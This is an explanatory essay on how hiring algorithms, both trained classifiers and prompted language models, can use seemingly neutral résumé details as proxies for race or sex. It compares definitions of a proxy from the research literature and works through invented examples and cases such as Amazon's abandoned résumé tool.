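# Proxy attributes and irrelevant properties in hiring models

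## What a hiring model does with an application

A hiring model is a computer program that takes in information about a job applicant and returns a score, a rank or a recommendation. Employers use such programs mainly to cut a large pool of applicants to a number that recruiters can read or interview. Some of the details a program receives, such as a language, a hobby, a postcode or even a way of playing a computer game, correlate with race or sex closely enough to stand in for them. This is so even when the program never receives the applicant's race or sex, which vendors often stress. Researchers call such a detail a proxy, though they define the word in several competing ways.

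SHRM, the American professional association for human resources (HR), surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for its report *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in their HR function. The share reporting AI anywhere in HR was 60% at extra-large organisations and 33% at small ones. The survey's definition of recruiting AI includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share of employers that use software to score people is presumably below 27%. The share of applications scored this way may well be higher, because the biggest employers use such software most and tend to receive the most applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from an earlier study that over 90% of US employers use "hiring algorithms" to screen or rank applicants. This probably does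 not contradict SHRM's 27%, because an old-fashioned keyword filter is also an algorithm.

### From the advertisement to the interview

Hiring involves a series of small decisions, and software can play a part in nearly all of them. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study of the American market written for the nonprofit Upturn, describes how software is used even before anyone applies. An employer chooses the audience for an online job advertisement, but the platform chooses who in that audience sees it, partly by predicting who will click or apply. Job boards also target particular jobseekers. When an employer on ZipRecruiter gave an applicant a thumbs-up, the site looked for jobseekers with similar characteristics and prompted them to apply. People who aren't shown the advertisement or prompted to apply may never learn of the job, and they receive no rejection.

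In the next stage, screening, many employers first ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. These "knockout" or "kill" questions apply a fixed rule that a person wrote. More elaborate software extracts the text of the résumé and compares it with the job description or with the employer's past choices. Rieke and Bogen describe a product named Ideal that gave each applicant a letter grade from A to D based on the employer's earlier screening and hiring decisions.

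Assessment games appeal to employers who recruit people with little work experience, such as new graduates. In one game from the vendor pymetrics, red and green dots flash on the screen and the player has to click on the red ones. Rieke and Bogen explain that the vendor used the game to measure impulsivity, attention span and the ability to learn from mistakes, although it looks like a test of reaction time.

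Video interviews seem to have changed since 2018, when the same authors described HireVue software that used facial expression and eye contact as well as voice and word choice. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), questioned employers about their tools through 2025. The ICO's *Key findings*, published in March 2026, list tools that score transcripts of answers and tools that predict personality from the language and tone of speech. The regulator saw no employer using AI to detect emotion in video.

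An employer's hiring process often uses products from several companies together. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, report that there are more than 250 commercial HR tools. They point out that a résumé parser that is unbiased on its own can still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off.

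*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes the seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search keywords without recording the choice. A platform then searches for candidates and ranks them by rules the agency cannot see. The analyst reviews the shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates. The agency gets no feedback from the interview stage that it could use to detect a discriminatory result.

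### Where a low score ends an application

Vendors usually describe their products as aids to a human who decides. That is roughly true for applicants near the top of the list, but often not for those near the bottom. Rieke and Bogen observed that hiring tools rarely make the decision to hire but "often automate rejections".

British evidence from 2025 supports this. Employers told the regulator that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select the candidates who would go forward. But according to the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence frequently suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. They approved the low score without checking it or did nothing, and the application went no further. This is hard to avoid when there are many applications. One company in the ICO's examples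 receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places in its yearly recruitment drive.

The ICO contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 of them were probably letting software decide about candidates without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers it spoke to had thought they were unlikely to be doing this. The ICO's *Introduction* explains that it chose employers that already seemed to use such tools, so the proportion does not apply to employers in general. The findings are better evidence of how easily an employer can misjudge its own hiring process.

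Bommasani and colleagues had access to pymetrics' records of about 4 million applications. They sort every score into "recommend" or "do not recommend", with the cut at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as pymetrics does when it publishes results. Some clients see traffic-light colours or five bands instead. On average, 41.8% of applications fall below the cut. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, and the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because no hiring team could read that many by hand. They did not observe the employers' final decisions, so this is an assumption, though a fair one at such volumes. It would be too strong for smaller pools, since earlier work they cite found that applicants in the bottom half of a ranking could still make the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

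### A classifier trained on an employer's own staff

The pymetrics model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories after being trained on cases whose categories are already recorded. Each piece of information it receives about a person is called a feature. Its features are a long list of numbers that the software derives from how applicants play 12 or 16 games, and it does not receive their résumés.

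A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. To get labels, pymetrics has the employer choose at least 50 people who currently hold the job, and uses their gameplay as the positive examples. It uses random profiles from its database as the negative examples. The training procedure then searches for a rule that gives high scores to the employees and low scores to the random players.

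The learned mapping is the rule that turns any list of features into a score, and nobody wrote it by hand. One of the simplest classifiers multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. An engineer decides to use weights, but the training examples determine their sizes. The engineer may have no opinion on why quick clicks in one game should count for more than patience in another.

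A high score means that the applicant plays like the people who now hold the job and unlike a random player. It doesn't show whether those people are good at the job, which depends on how well the employer chose its examples.

The label a model learns to predict varies from tool to tool. Rieke and Bogen report that in 2018 pymetrics separated an employer's top performers from its other employees, and they found that other vendors' tools learned from performance reviews, promotions, sales figures or past hiring decisions. Most of these labels contain an earlier judgement of a colleague or an applicant, and a model that predicts the label well will reproduce that judgement, including any flaws.

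### A language model with a prompt

A general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces a score differently. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, largely by having it predict the next word, and then tunes it to follow instructions. An employer can use it without further training by writing a prompt that contains the job description and the résumé and asks the model to assess the applicant.

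In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models in two setups that imitate this kind of use. In one, the model scores each résumé from 1 to 100 against the job description, and the résumés with the highest score make the shortlist. In the other, the model gets two résumés in one prompt and answers A, B or tie.

The model has no labels for hiring at this employer, because nobody has shown it past applicants marked as good or bad hires. Its features are all the words of the résumé, from the line about choir practice to the line about accounting software. It still has a learned mapping from résumé to score, but that mapping is a by-product of training for other purposes, and the wording of the prompt can shift it. For example, Tan and colleagues compared a bare request for a score with a request for two or three sentences of explanation first.

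The two kinds of tool are not clearly separate in commercial products. Sharma and Molamohammadi report résumé screeners that use variants of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, for parsing and matching. They also describe an emerging practice of using large language models to write synthetic training data for other systems. A classifier trained on such data could learn associations from a language model that the employer has never used.

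An auditor checking a classifier can ask for the training examples and question the label. An employer using a prompted language model has no such file, so most of the evidence has to come from feeding in applications and examining the outputs. Both kinds of tool can be tested repeatedly on the same application, unlike a human recruiter, who can't reread a résumé as if for the first time. The pymetrics models return the same score for the same gameplay every time, which allowed Bommasani and colleagues to compute how applicants would have fared at positions they never applied for. Tan and colleagues set the language models' randomness to zero and found little variation across repeated runs.

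### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts employment decisions. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. An employer can discriminate by treating a person worse because of such an attribute, for example by discarding applications from women. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. An employer can also apply a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another, such as a minimum height, which shuts out more women than men. This is called disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, and the employer has a defence if it can show that the job requires the rule.

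Auditors look for the effect of a neutral rule by comparing groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the tool recommends or advances. If the tool advances 120 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, the rates are 60% and 45%. Auditors can't tell from this gap alone what caused it.

A hiring model that never receives race or sex may still receive details that suggest them. Suppose someone in Singapore applies for a job that doesn't ask for any particular language, and the employer removes the name from the résumé. Near the end, the résumé lists English, Malay and Jawi (an Arabic-based script for writing Malay), volunteering at a mosque, and baking as a hobby. A second résumé has the same education, work history and small weaknesses, but lists English, Mandarin and Hokkien, volunteering at a community repair scheme, and building custom PCs. Many readers in Singapore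 would take the first applicant for a Malay woman and the second for a Chinese man, though they might be wrong about either. Tan and colleagues added these details to otherwise identical résumés. A detail that an auditor varies in this way to signal a group is called a marker.

If a model gives both résumés the same score, the markers are harmless for that model and that job. If the scores differ, the lower one may fall below the cutoff, and probably nobody will notice, because managers seldom open those files. The task is to find out whether such a detail changes who gets through, and why. The languages line may be working as a sign of ethnicity, or as a skill that would help with customers, which an employer could perhaps defend. The difference may also come from the length of the added text. The selection rates could look the same in all three cases.

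## Decide what will count as a proxy

Suppose the employer in Singapore trains a classifier on its own records, and the classifier scores applicants higher if their résumés list Mandarin. Chinese applicants list Mandarin far more often than Malay applicants do. There are at least two possible explanations for the higher scores. The records might show whom past recruiters hired, and those recruiters favoured Chinese applicants. Or the records might show sales, and staff who speak Mandarin sell more because many customers speak it.

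Mandarin may be a proxy for ethnicity in both cases, only in the first, or in neither, depending on which of several seriously proposed definitions is used. An auditor therefore has to choose a definition before looking at the results, since otherwise it is too easy to pick the one that gives a convenient answer.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed the competing definitions and broke them down into a handful of relationships, or "elements", among three things: P, the possible proxy; T, the target, which here is the protected attribute; and Ŷ ("Y-hat"), the model's prediction. Tschantz found no set of elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient. The word "proxy" fits better as more elements hold and as they hold more strongly.

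### The elements, applied to one feature

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 700 Chinese and 300 Malay (all numbers in this example are invented). Mandarin appears on the résumés of 630 Chinese and 15 Malay applicants. P is the Mandarin entry, T is ethnicity, and Ŷ is the model's output, "recommend" or "do not recommend".

Capacity is how accurately P can recreate T. Someone who guessed "Chinese" for every applicant who lists Mandarin and "Malay" for everyone else would be right 915 times out of 1,000, compared with 700 for someone who guessed "Chinese" every time. Mandarin clearly has capacity, but capacity is a matter of degree and Tschantz offers no cutoff.

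Proxy use means that P helps cause Ŷ. The simplest check is to change only P in the application. If deleting Mandarin lowers a score from 0.54 to 0.47, and the cutoff is 0.5, the entry changed the decision. If a model receives the languages but ignores them, Mandarin would not be used as a proxy, even though it has a high capacity to be one.

The next element, target unused, holds when the model doesn't use ethnicity itself. Most discussions of proxies assume this, because they start with the protected attribute being removed from the data. Tschantz doesn't require it. A model can use ethnicity and also use Mandarin because Mandarin correlates with ethnicity, which seems at least as bad as using Mandarin alone.

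Bottom-line impact is an association between Ŷ and T. If the model recommends 350 of the 700 Chinese applicants (50%) and 90 of the 300 Malay applicants (30%), the gap of 20 percentage points is a bottom-line impact, even if it comes from the schools on the résumés rather than languages.

The remaining elements, which Tschantz calls second-order, concern whether one of these relationships causes another. Proxy use is consequential if it causes the bottom-line impact. To check this, the auditor blanks the Mandarin entry for everyone and reruns the model. If the model now recommends 46% of Chinese applicants and 43% of Malay applicants, Mandarin accounted for most of the gap. If the gap stays near 20 points, Mandarin changes individual decisions but the disparity has another source.

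The auditor can blank a value by deleting it, marking it as missing or replacing it with the population average, and Tschantz notes that these methods may give different results. Retraining the model without Mandarin is a separate experiment, because the new model may use another feature in its place.

Substitution means the model uses Mandarin because it can't use ethnicity. To test for this, the auditor trains a second model that also receives ethnicity and compares the weight on Mandarin in the two models. If the weight is much smaller in the second model, Mandarin was probably standing in for ethnicity. If it is about the same, Mandarin predicts the label for some other reason.

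This comparison can mislead when two features predict equally well. In Tschantz's example, both features match the outcome exactly. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, can give each feature a weight of 0.5 when trained on both, but a weight of 1 when trained on either alone. An auditor could conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they suspected first.

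Finally, capacity can induce use, meaning that the model uses Mandarin because Mandarin tracks ethnicity. An auditor could test for this by training models on data with and without the link between the two, and checking whether Mandarin still gets weight when the link is gone. However, there is no standard way to remove such a link. Induced use usually accompanies substitution, but it can occur without it because some training methods give weight to every feature that correlates with the label. Given both ethnicity and Mandarin, such a method would use both, so Mandarin would get its weight from its link with ethnicity without replacing anything.

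### Correlation alone accuses almost everything

Some authors call any feature a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute. Tschantz warns that this permits "proxy fishing", in which an auditor can flag almost any feature as a proxy, because nearly everything correlates at least weakly with an attribute like race.

The size of the correlation also depends on the population. Speaking Mandarin correlates strongly with ethnicity in Singapore but very weakly in Beijing, where nearly everybody speaks it. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool whose vendor markets it worldwide but whose users are in the United States, particularly in Georgia, and most of all in Atlanta. A feature might correlate with race in the United States as a whole but not in Georgia, and yet correlate strongly in Atlanta. Any of these populations is a defensible choice for deciding whether the feature has capacity.

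How well a feature predicts a protected attribute can depend on other features. The language someone speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant once you know which country they live in. An auditor can account for such combinations, but a rich data set contains so many subgroups that some will show a correlation by chance. The audit sample may also differ from the training sample, and then the two sides can argue about whether the correlation exists.

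Defining a proxy by correlation can give strange results, even when the correlation is strong. For example, the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is associated with race. But when a medical model uses a test for the variant to predict the disease, it seems odd to call the result a proxy for race, because it is the most direct evidence there is.

Datta and colleagues, in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), require a tighter link, in which the proxy and the protected attribute each predict the other. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. The room someone uses is a proxy for sex. Their locker number also reveals their sex, but it isn't a proxy because nobody can work out the number from the person's sex. This test seems too strict for résumés. Membership of a women's choir reveals an applicant's sex almost perfectly,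 but most women aren't in one, so choir membership alone would fail the test.

Counting a feature as a proxy only if it can predict a protected attribute and the model also uses it doesn't narrow the list much, because many training methods give nearly every available feature a little weight. An auditor needs to measure how much each feature reveals about the protected attribute and how much it changes decisions, and to start with the largest effects.

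### Definitions that look at reasons, causes or outputs

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the discriminator "at least in part" because it harms the group. In Tschantz's scheme this is use induced by capacity. No one has to intend the harm, because a model trained only to predict accurately will find a stand-in for any protected attribute if the attribute helps it predict and permitted data can't replace it.

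Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry genes that raise their cancer risk. If the insurer controlled for genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would predict claims just as well after controlling for race.

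The same reasoning separates the two stories about Mandarin. If past recruiters favoured Chinese applicants whatever languages they spoke, Mandarin would stop predicting who got hired once the model knew each applicant's ethnicity. If Mandarin helps employees sell, it would still predict sales even then.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) objects that this definition leaves out postcodes in lending, which many people think of as the classic proxy. A postcode predicts repayment partly through wealth and income, so it would still be predictive after controlling for race. Hellman reads the definition as requiring the feature's predictive power to come only from its link with the group. The original wording, "at least in part", is looser, and some postcodes would presumably meet it. But the objection still applies wherever permitted data such as income explain the whole pattern.

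Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definitions Tschantz reports, start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For them a proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning something downstream of it, that the auditor chooses to label as a proxy. "Potential proxy discrimination" needs only a path of arrows from the proxy to the prediction. That is a weak condition, since a model may receive an input and ignore it. Full "proxy discrimination" requires that setting the proxy to different values changes the distribution of predictions:

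Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | do(P = p)] ≠ Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | do(P = p′)]

The "do" means intervening to give applicants the value p, as in an experiment, rather than selecting those who already have it. Other features can change in response. If speaking Mandarin had led someone to a job at a bank with Mandarin-speaking clients, that job would change too. An auditor who edits only the languages line holds the work history fixed, and so measures only the direct effect. The two measurements can disagree in either direction, because an indirect effect may cancel the direct one or exist without it.

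The causal definition misses some good stand-ins, because a stand-in need not be caused by what it stands in for. In Tschantz's counterexample, an employer wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs, so it prefers people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, but neither causes the other.

Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes instead to ignore the features and test for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from knowing another. In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its output carries about 0.278 bits of information about race, where 0 means none and 1 means the output reveals race completely. A law might presume proxy discrimination above, say, 0.1 bits.

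The number is attractive because nobody has to find the proxy among hundreds of features. But it measures only bottom-line impact, so it doesn't show whether a gap comes from a proxy or from something else. The suggested ceiling is also surprisingly lenient. A model that recommended 65% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, in groups of equal size, would score about 0.07 bits and pass. It would fail the US guideline that calls for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's.

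### What makes a feature a proxy at all

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls this the hard proxy problem. According to the abstract of Johnson's 2025 paper on PhilPeople, we first have to settle what it means for an algorithm with access only to seemingly neutral features to use them as proxies. Detecting proxies is a separate, practical problem, and even someone who could see every weight in the model would still have to settle what counts as one.

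Hellman reports Johnson's view that a feature is a proxy for a protected group when past discrimination against that group explains why using the feature picks out the people it does. The feature need not correlate with membership in the group today. This view explains well why postcodes in a segregated city bother people more than most other correlated features do.

The most serious difficulty is that many features seem to stand in for a group without any history of mistreatment. Hellman points out that people with a genetic disease would form support groups even in a society that had never mistreated them. Muslims would likewise volunteer at mosques in a perfectly fair society, and a model that marked applicants down for it would still be picking out Muslims. Hellman also doubts Johnson's method of testing the theory against cases that feel morally dubious, because those feelings may reflect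 how we ought to treat a feature rather than what the feature is.

Hellman thinks people legitimately use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections, and that there is no way to pick the correct use. Hellman would have us openly ask the moral question instead, which is whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others. An auditor who thinks discrimination requires a person to take race or sex as a reason will find almost no proxies in learned models, since a model has no reasons of its own. Hellman thinks it is enough that the attribute causes the treatment, and that protected attributes are special because treating people differently on account of these attributes tends to demean them.

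Hellman discusses a hiring system that marked down graduates of two women's colleges, Wellesley and Smith. Attending Wellesley is a proxy for sex because sex is a cause of attendance and excluding Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcode is harder to classify, and being the first in one's family to attend college doesn't qualify as a proxy for race.

This works for features with a public meaning, but hiring models often use features that have none. Suppose a pattern of clicks in an assessment game tracks sex and lowers women's scores. Nobody knows what such a pattern expresses, so it is hard to see how it could demean anyone, and Hellman's account would apparently permit it. That seems to me the wrong result for an audit, because the women still lose the job. *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, by the philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen,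 raises a different difficulty by arguing that some algorithmic cases are a third form of discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with treating the proxy as if it were the attribute.

### A feature that helps with the job and tracks a group

The sales version of the Mandarin story is awkward because Mandarin helps with the work, but rewarding it also lowers the share of Malay applicants who get through. The problem isn't limited to Singapore. Frank Fagan observes in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (2025) that speaking several languages correlates with being Hispanic in the United States.

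The definitions give different results here, as the table shows for the invented applicant pool. The table is based on the assumption that blanking the Mandarin entry closes most of the gap in both stories.

| Definition | Recruiters favoured Chinese applicants | Mandarin helps sales |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Proxy | Proxy |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Proxy, if the auditor labels it one | Proxy, if the auditor labels it one |
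| Swisher, ceiling of 0.1 bits | Passes, at about 0.03 bits | Passes, at about 0.03 bits |
| Johnson | Proxy | Probably not a proxy |

The definition could include an exception for job-related features. But a trained model favours features that correlate with its label, so every feature it relies on looks statistically job-related. Mandarin would qualify even in the first story, where the label records the recruiters' preferences. The exception would therefore cover the cases auditors most need to find.

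It is better to separate finding proxy use from deciding whether it is justified. Datta and colleagues do this by referring each instance of proxy use to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person or a rule that decides whether the use is appropriate. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* (2018) describes a way to search regression models for proxies, and also allows for inputs an employer can justify as a "business necessity".

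### The working definition

From here on, a feature or combination of features is a proxy if it carries information about a protected attribute, affects the model's decisions, and thereby changes the group's outcomes. In Tschantz's terms, this combines capacity, proxy use and something close to consequential use, but slightly wider because it doesn't require an overall gap. For example, if Malay applicants lose 30 recommendations because of the Mandarin feature and happen to gain 30 from another feature, the selection rates look equal, but Mandarin is still a proxy.

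The definition leaves out intention, history and why the feature is useful. An auditor can seldom establish these from the model alone, and applicants lose the same opportunities whatever the answers are. The definition also leaves the auditor to choose which populations to measure and how large an effect must be to count. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no inherent quality makes a variable a proxy for race, and that programmers who treat the answer as obvious are relying on their own racial intuition. The auditor should therefore write these choices down before running any tests.

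Under this definition, Mandarin is a proxy in both stories. The employer whose customers speak Mandarin may well have a good reason to keep it, but the employer must produce evidence about the job, and a correlation with its own past decisions is not enough.

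## Trace how an irrelevant feature gained weight

An auditor who finds that a classifier gives weight to Mandarin has to find what in the training data produced it. Often the cause is an old bias in the label. When the employer deletes the protected attribute, training shifts part of that bias onto features that correlate with the attribute. A small invented example shows how large that part can be.

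### A club membership worth 5.5 points

Suppose managers have rated an employer's staff for years, and the employer trains a model to predict the ratings. Half of the staff belong to group A=1 and half to group A=0. The managers add 10 points to the rating of everyone in A=1, however well the person works:

rating = skill + 10·A + noise

The two groups are equally skilled, and the noise is random. The employer deletes A, so the model receives only an accurate measure of skill and a feature P, which is 1 if the person's résumé lists a certain club and 0 if it doesn't. Membership has nothing to do with skill, but 60% of people in A=1 list the club, compared with 10% in A=0.

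Out of 1,000 employees, 350 list the club, and 300 of those (86%) are in A=1. Of the 650 who don't list it, 200 (31%) are in A=1. So the managers gave club members 8.6 undeserved points on average, and gave everyone else 3.1. Among people of equal skill, members' ratings are about 5.5 points higher. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model, chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible, and it gives the club exactly this difference:

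weight on P = 10 · Cov(A, P) / Var(P) = 10 · 0.125 / 0.2275 ≈ 5.5

Cov(A, P), the covariance of A and P, is here the share of staff who are in A=1 and list the club (0.30) minus the share expected if the two were unrelated (0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175). Var(P), the variance of P, is 0.35 × 0.65. Statisticians call the result omitted-variable bias, because P's weight reflects the effect of a variable missing from the model.

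The 5.5 points go to 60% of people in A=1 and 10% of those in A=0, so A=1 scores about 2.7 points higher on average. Deleting A removed almost three-quarters of the managers' bias, but the remaining bias is distributed differently. Club members in A=0 now get a bonus that managers never gave them, while people in A=1 who don't list the club score no better than equally skilled non-members in A=0.

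If the employer puts A back into the data, the weight on P drops to zero and A gets the full 10 points. Tschantz calls this pattern substitution.

Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal the problem, because the club helps the model predict the managers' ratings, which is what the employer asked it to do. Adding P lowers the mean squared error against those ratings by about 6.9 but raises the error against true skill by the same amount (ignoring any constant added to everyone's score). An employer normally has the ratings and no record of true skill, so it sees only the improvement.

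### Hundreds of weak clues

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let Â be the best linear guess at A that the model can make from all the features together. As long as those features are unrelated to skill, least squares produces

score = skill + 10·Â

and the average gap between the groups is 10 times the gap in Â. That gap turns out to equal R², the share of the variation in A that the features predict, which runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

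For an attribute A coded 0 or 1, the difference between the two groups' averages of any quantity equals that quantity's covariance with A divided by the variance of A. The covariance of the guess Â with A equals the variance of Â, because least squares leaves errors uncorrelated with the guess. The difference between the groups' average guesses is therefore the variance of Â divided by the variance of A, which is the definition of R².

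So the share of the old bias that returns is R². The club alone has an R² of 0.27, which gives the 2.7 points. This holds for a bias of any size and groups of unequal size, but it assumes plenty of data and a bias that adds the same amount to everyone in the group. Somewhat less of the bias will usually return if the method penalises large weights.

Very weak features can have a large combined effect. Suppose 40% of applicants with A=1 and 30% of those with A=0 list a certain hobby. The hobby has an R² of 0.011 and would restore about a tenth of a point on its own. If 810 details of this strength are unrelated to one another within each group, they have a combined R² of 0.9 and restore 9 of the 10 points. If each detail were as informative as the club, 24 would be enough. In the 810-detail model, each detail has a weight of about 0.11 points, so an auditor who deleted any one of them would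 see almost no change and might conclude that the model has no proxies.

This is why researchers, as Tschantz reports, have little faith in simply hiding the attribute. How high R² gets for real applications has to be measured, but a model that reads whole résumés has thousands of details to combine.

### Labels that record someone's preference

The managers' 10 points could stand for any preference that influenced the label. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the most often cited case, a résumé tool that Amazon abandoned. The report relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

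An Amazon team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models covered some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills, since nearly every applicant had them. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

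Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but according to Dastin's sources, this didn't rule out the models sorting candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. By the arithmetic above, neutralising a handful of terms out of 50,000 hardly lowers R² if the others carry much the same information.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

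The usual explanation, repeated by Fortune (2018), that most of the résumés came from men isn't enough by itself to account for a penalty on the word "women's". Suppose a company has 800 male and 200 female applicants and hires 10% of each group, and half of the women use the word, including half of those hired. The company has then hired 10 of the 100 people with the word and 90 of the 900 without it. Both rates are 10%, so a model trained to tell hired from rejected applicants would give the word no weight. The model would penalize the word if the company hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the training compared successful candidates with a more balanced outside pool.

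Dastin doesn't report which outcome Amazon's models learned to predict, so biased labels are a plausible but unproven explanation. Some of the weights may have been noise, since Dastin's sources said that the data had other problems, that the tool often recommended unqualified people, and that its results were close to random.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a hiring experiment in which the label is clearer. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. Any preference the interviewers had corresponds to the 10 points.

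Switching to a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion only partly helps. Rieke and Bogen mention an employer that wanted workers who would stay and found that the distance between home and work predicted length of service better than any other variable, but also correlated strongly with race. This can happen without managers favouring anyone. Distance presumably predicts who stays because long commutes wear people out, and segregated housing links distance to race.

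### Coincidences in a small staff

Some features gain weight by luck. The standard example is a model that gave weight to being named Jared and to having played lacrosse in high school, but it is weakly sourced. Rieke and Bogen report in one sentence that an unnamed résumé-screening company found its model had identified both as strong signals of success. They don't say how many employees the model learned from or how large the weights were. *High Tech Hiring*, a later law journal piece, cites only their report for its claim that the tool found workers with these traits "tended to be more successful". That wording presents a quirk of the model as a finding about workers.

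Rieke and Bogen offer the story as an example of biased performance reviews, but others could just as easily read it as a coincidence. Nothing published about the case shows which it was. But such coincidences are certain to occur when a model has many features and few employees to learn from.

Suppose an employer labels 50 people as top performers and 50 as ordinary. Their résumés contain 1,000 details that have nothing to do with performance, and exactly six of the 100 people share each one. The chance that all six holders of a detail are top performers is about 1.3%, so about 13 details should appear only among the top performers and about 13 only among the rest. A training procedure with no protection against this will treat the first 13 as signs of talent. With 1,000 employees and 60 holders per detail, the chance that all 60 fall in the same group is effectively zero.

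A chance correlation is as likely to favour men as women. It still does harm when it involves a feature like a first name, because almost everyone called Jared is a man. If the employer's reviews also favour men, that bias adds to the effect of chance and makes male names and sports more likely to gain weight.

An auditor can often distinguish a coincidence from a bias in the reviews by testing the model on employees who weren't in its training data. A coincidental pattern should disappear, but a bias in the reviews will remain because the same managers rated the new employees. So if the pattern holds, the auditor knows only that it is stable, and still can't tell whether the reviews are fair.

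### Current staff as the positive examples

A tool can also learn without ratings by comparing current staff with outsiders, as the pymetrics classifiers do. Bommasani and colleagues say the employer influences the result mainly by choosing which employees to use.

In the club example, let A=1 be men, and suppose 80% of the staff are men while the comparison pool is half men and half women. Then 50% of the staff list the club (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), against 35% of the pool. A classifier that uses only the club would give a member about 1.9 times a non-member's odds of being "like our staff". This result does not require any manager to have underrated a woman. The staff may be mostly male because of past discrimination, because few women applied, or because the firm grew out of a group of college friends, and the training data would look the same in each case.

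In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman (2018) explains the Amazon result along these lines, pointing out that the company's software engineers were overwhelmingly male. That explanation would fit better if the models had learned what an Amazon engineer's résumé looks like than if they had learned to separate good applicants from bad ones.

The employer could instead compare its best employees with its other employees. Both groups come from the same mostly male workplace, so the imbalance largely cancels out. But any bias in judging who is best then enters the model through the label.

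### Associations from text

When an employer prompts a language model to assess résumés, the weight the model gives a detail comes largely from its training text. To predict the next word, the model had to learn which words tend to occur together. Text about a hobby often mentions the kind of people who pursue it, and writers have opinions about those people. A line about the hobby can therefore shift the model's assessment even if no employer has ever favored or penalized applicants for it.

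*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested whether such biases depend on the training data and found that models can absorb biases from it. In an example closer to hiring, Recruiting News Network reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to write résumés for various jobs, it made the women younger and less qualified than the men.

Developers then tune their models, partly to suppress this, but the tuning seems to work better on direct questions than on indirect ones. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models can pass explicit tests for bias and still make biased associations, much as people with egalitarian beliefs can.

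The leftover bias does not always match the human one. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and language models on the same survey experiments, which ask them to judge invented individuals with varying attributes. In the American labour market task, the human respondents showed no significant effect of gender or race. The language models were significantly less likely to hire men, and both Llama and Mistral were more likely to hire African Americans than white applicants. For education and political registration, the instruction-tuned models were biased in the same direction as people.

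Tuning against bias may have overcorrected for the attributes that developers worry about most, though the comparison can't establish that. Auditors need to measure the direction of an effect, because a feature that signals "woman" could raise a score in one model and lower it in another.

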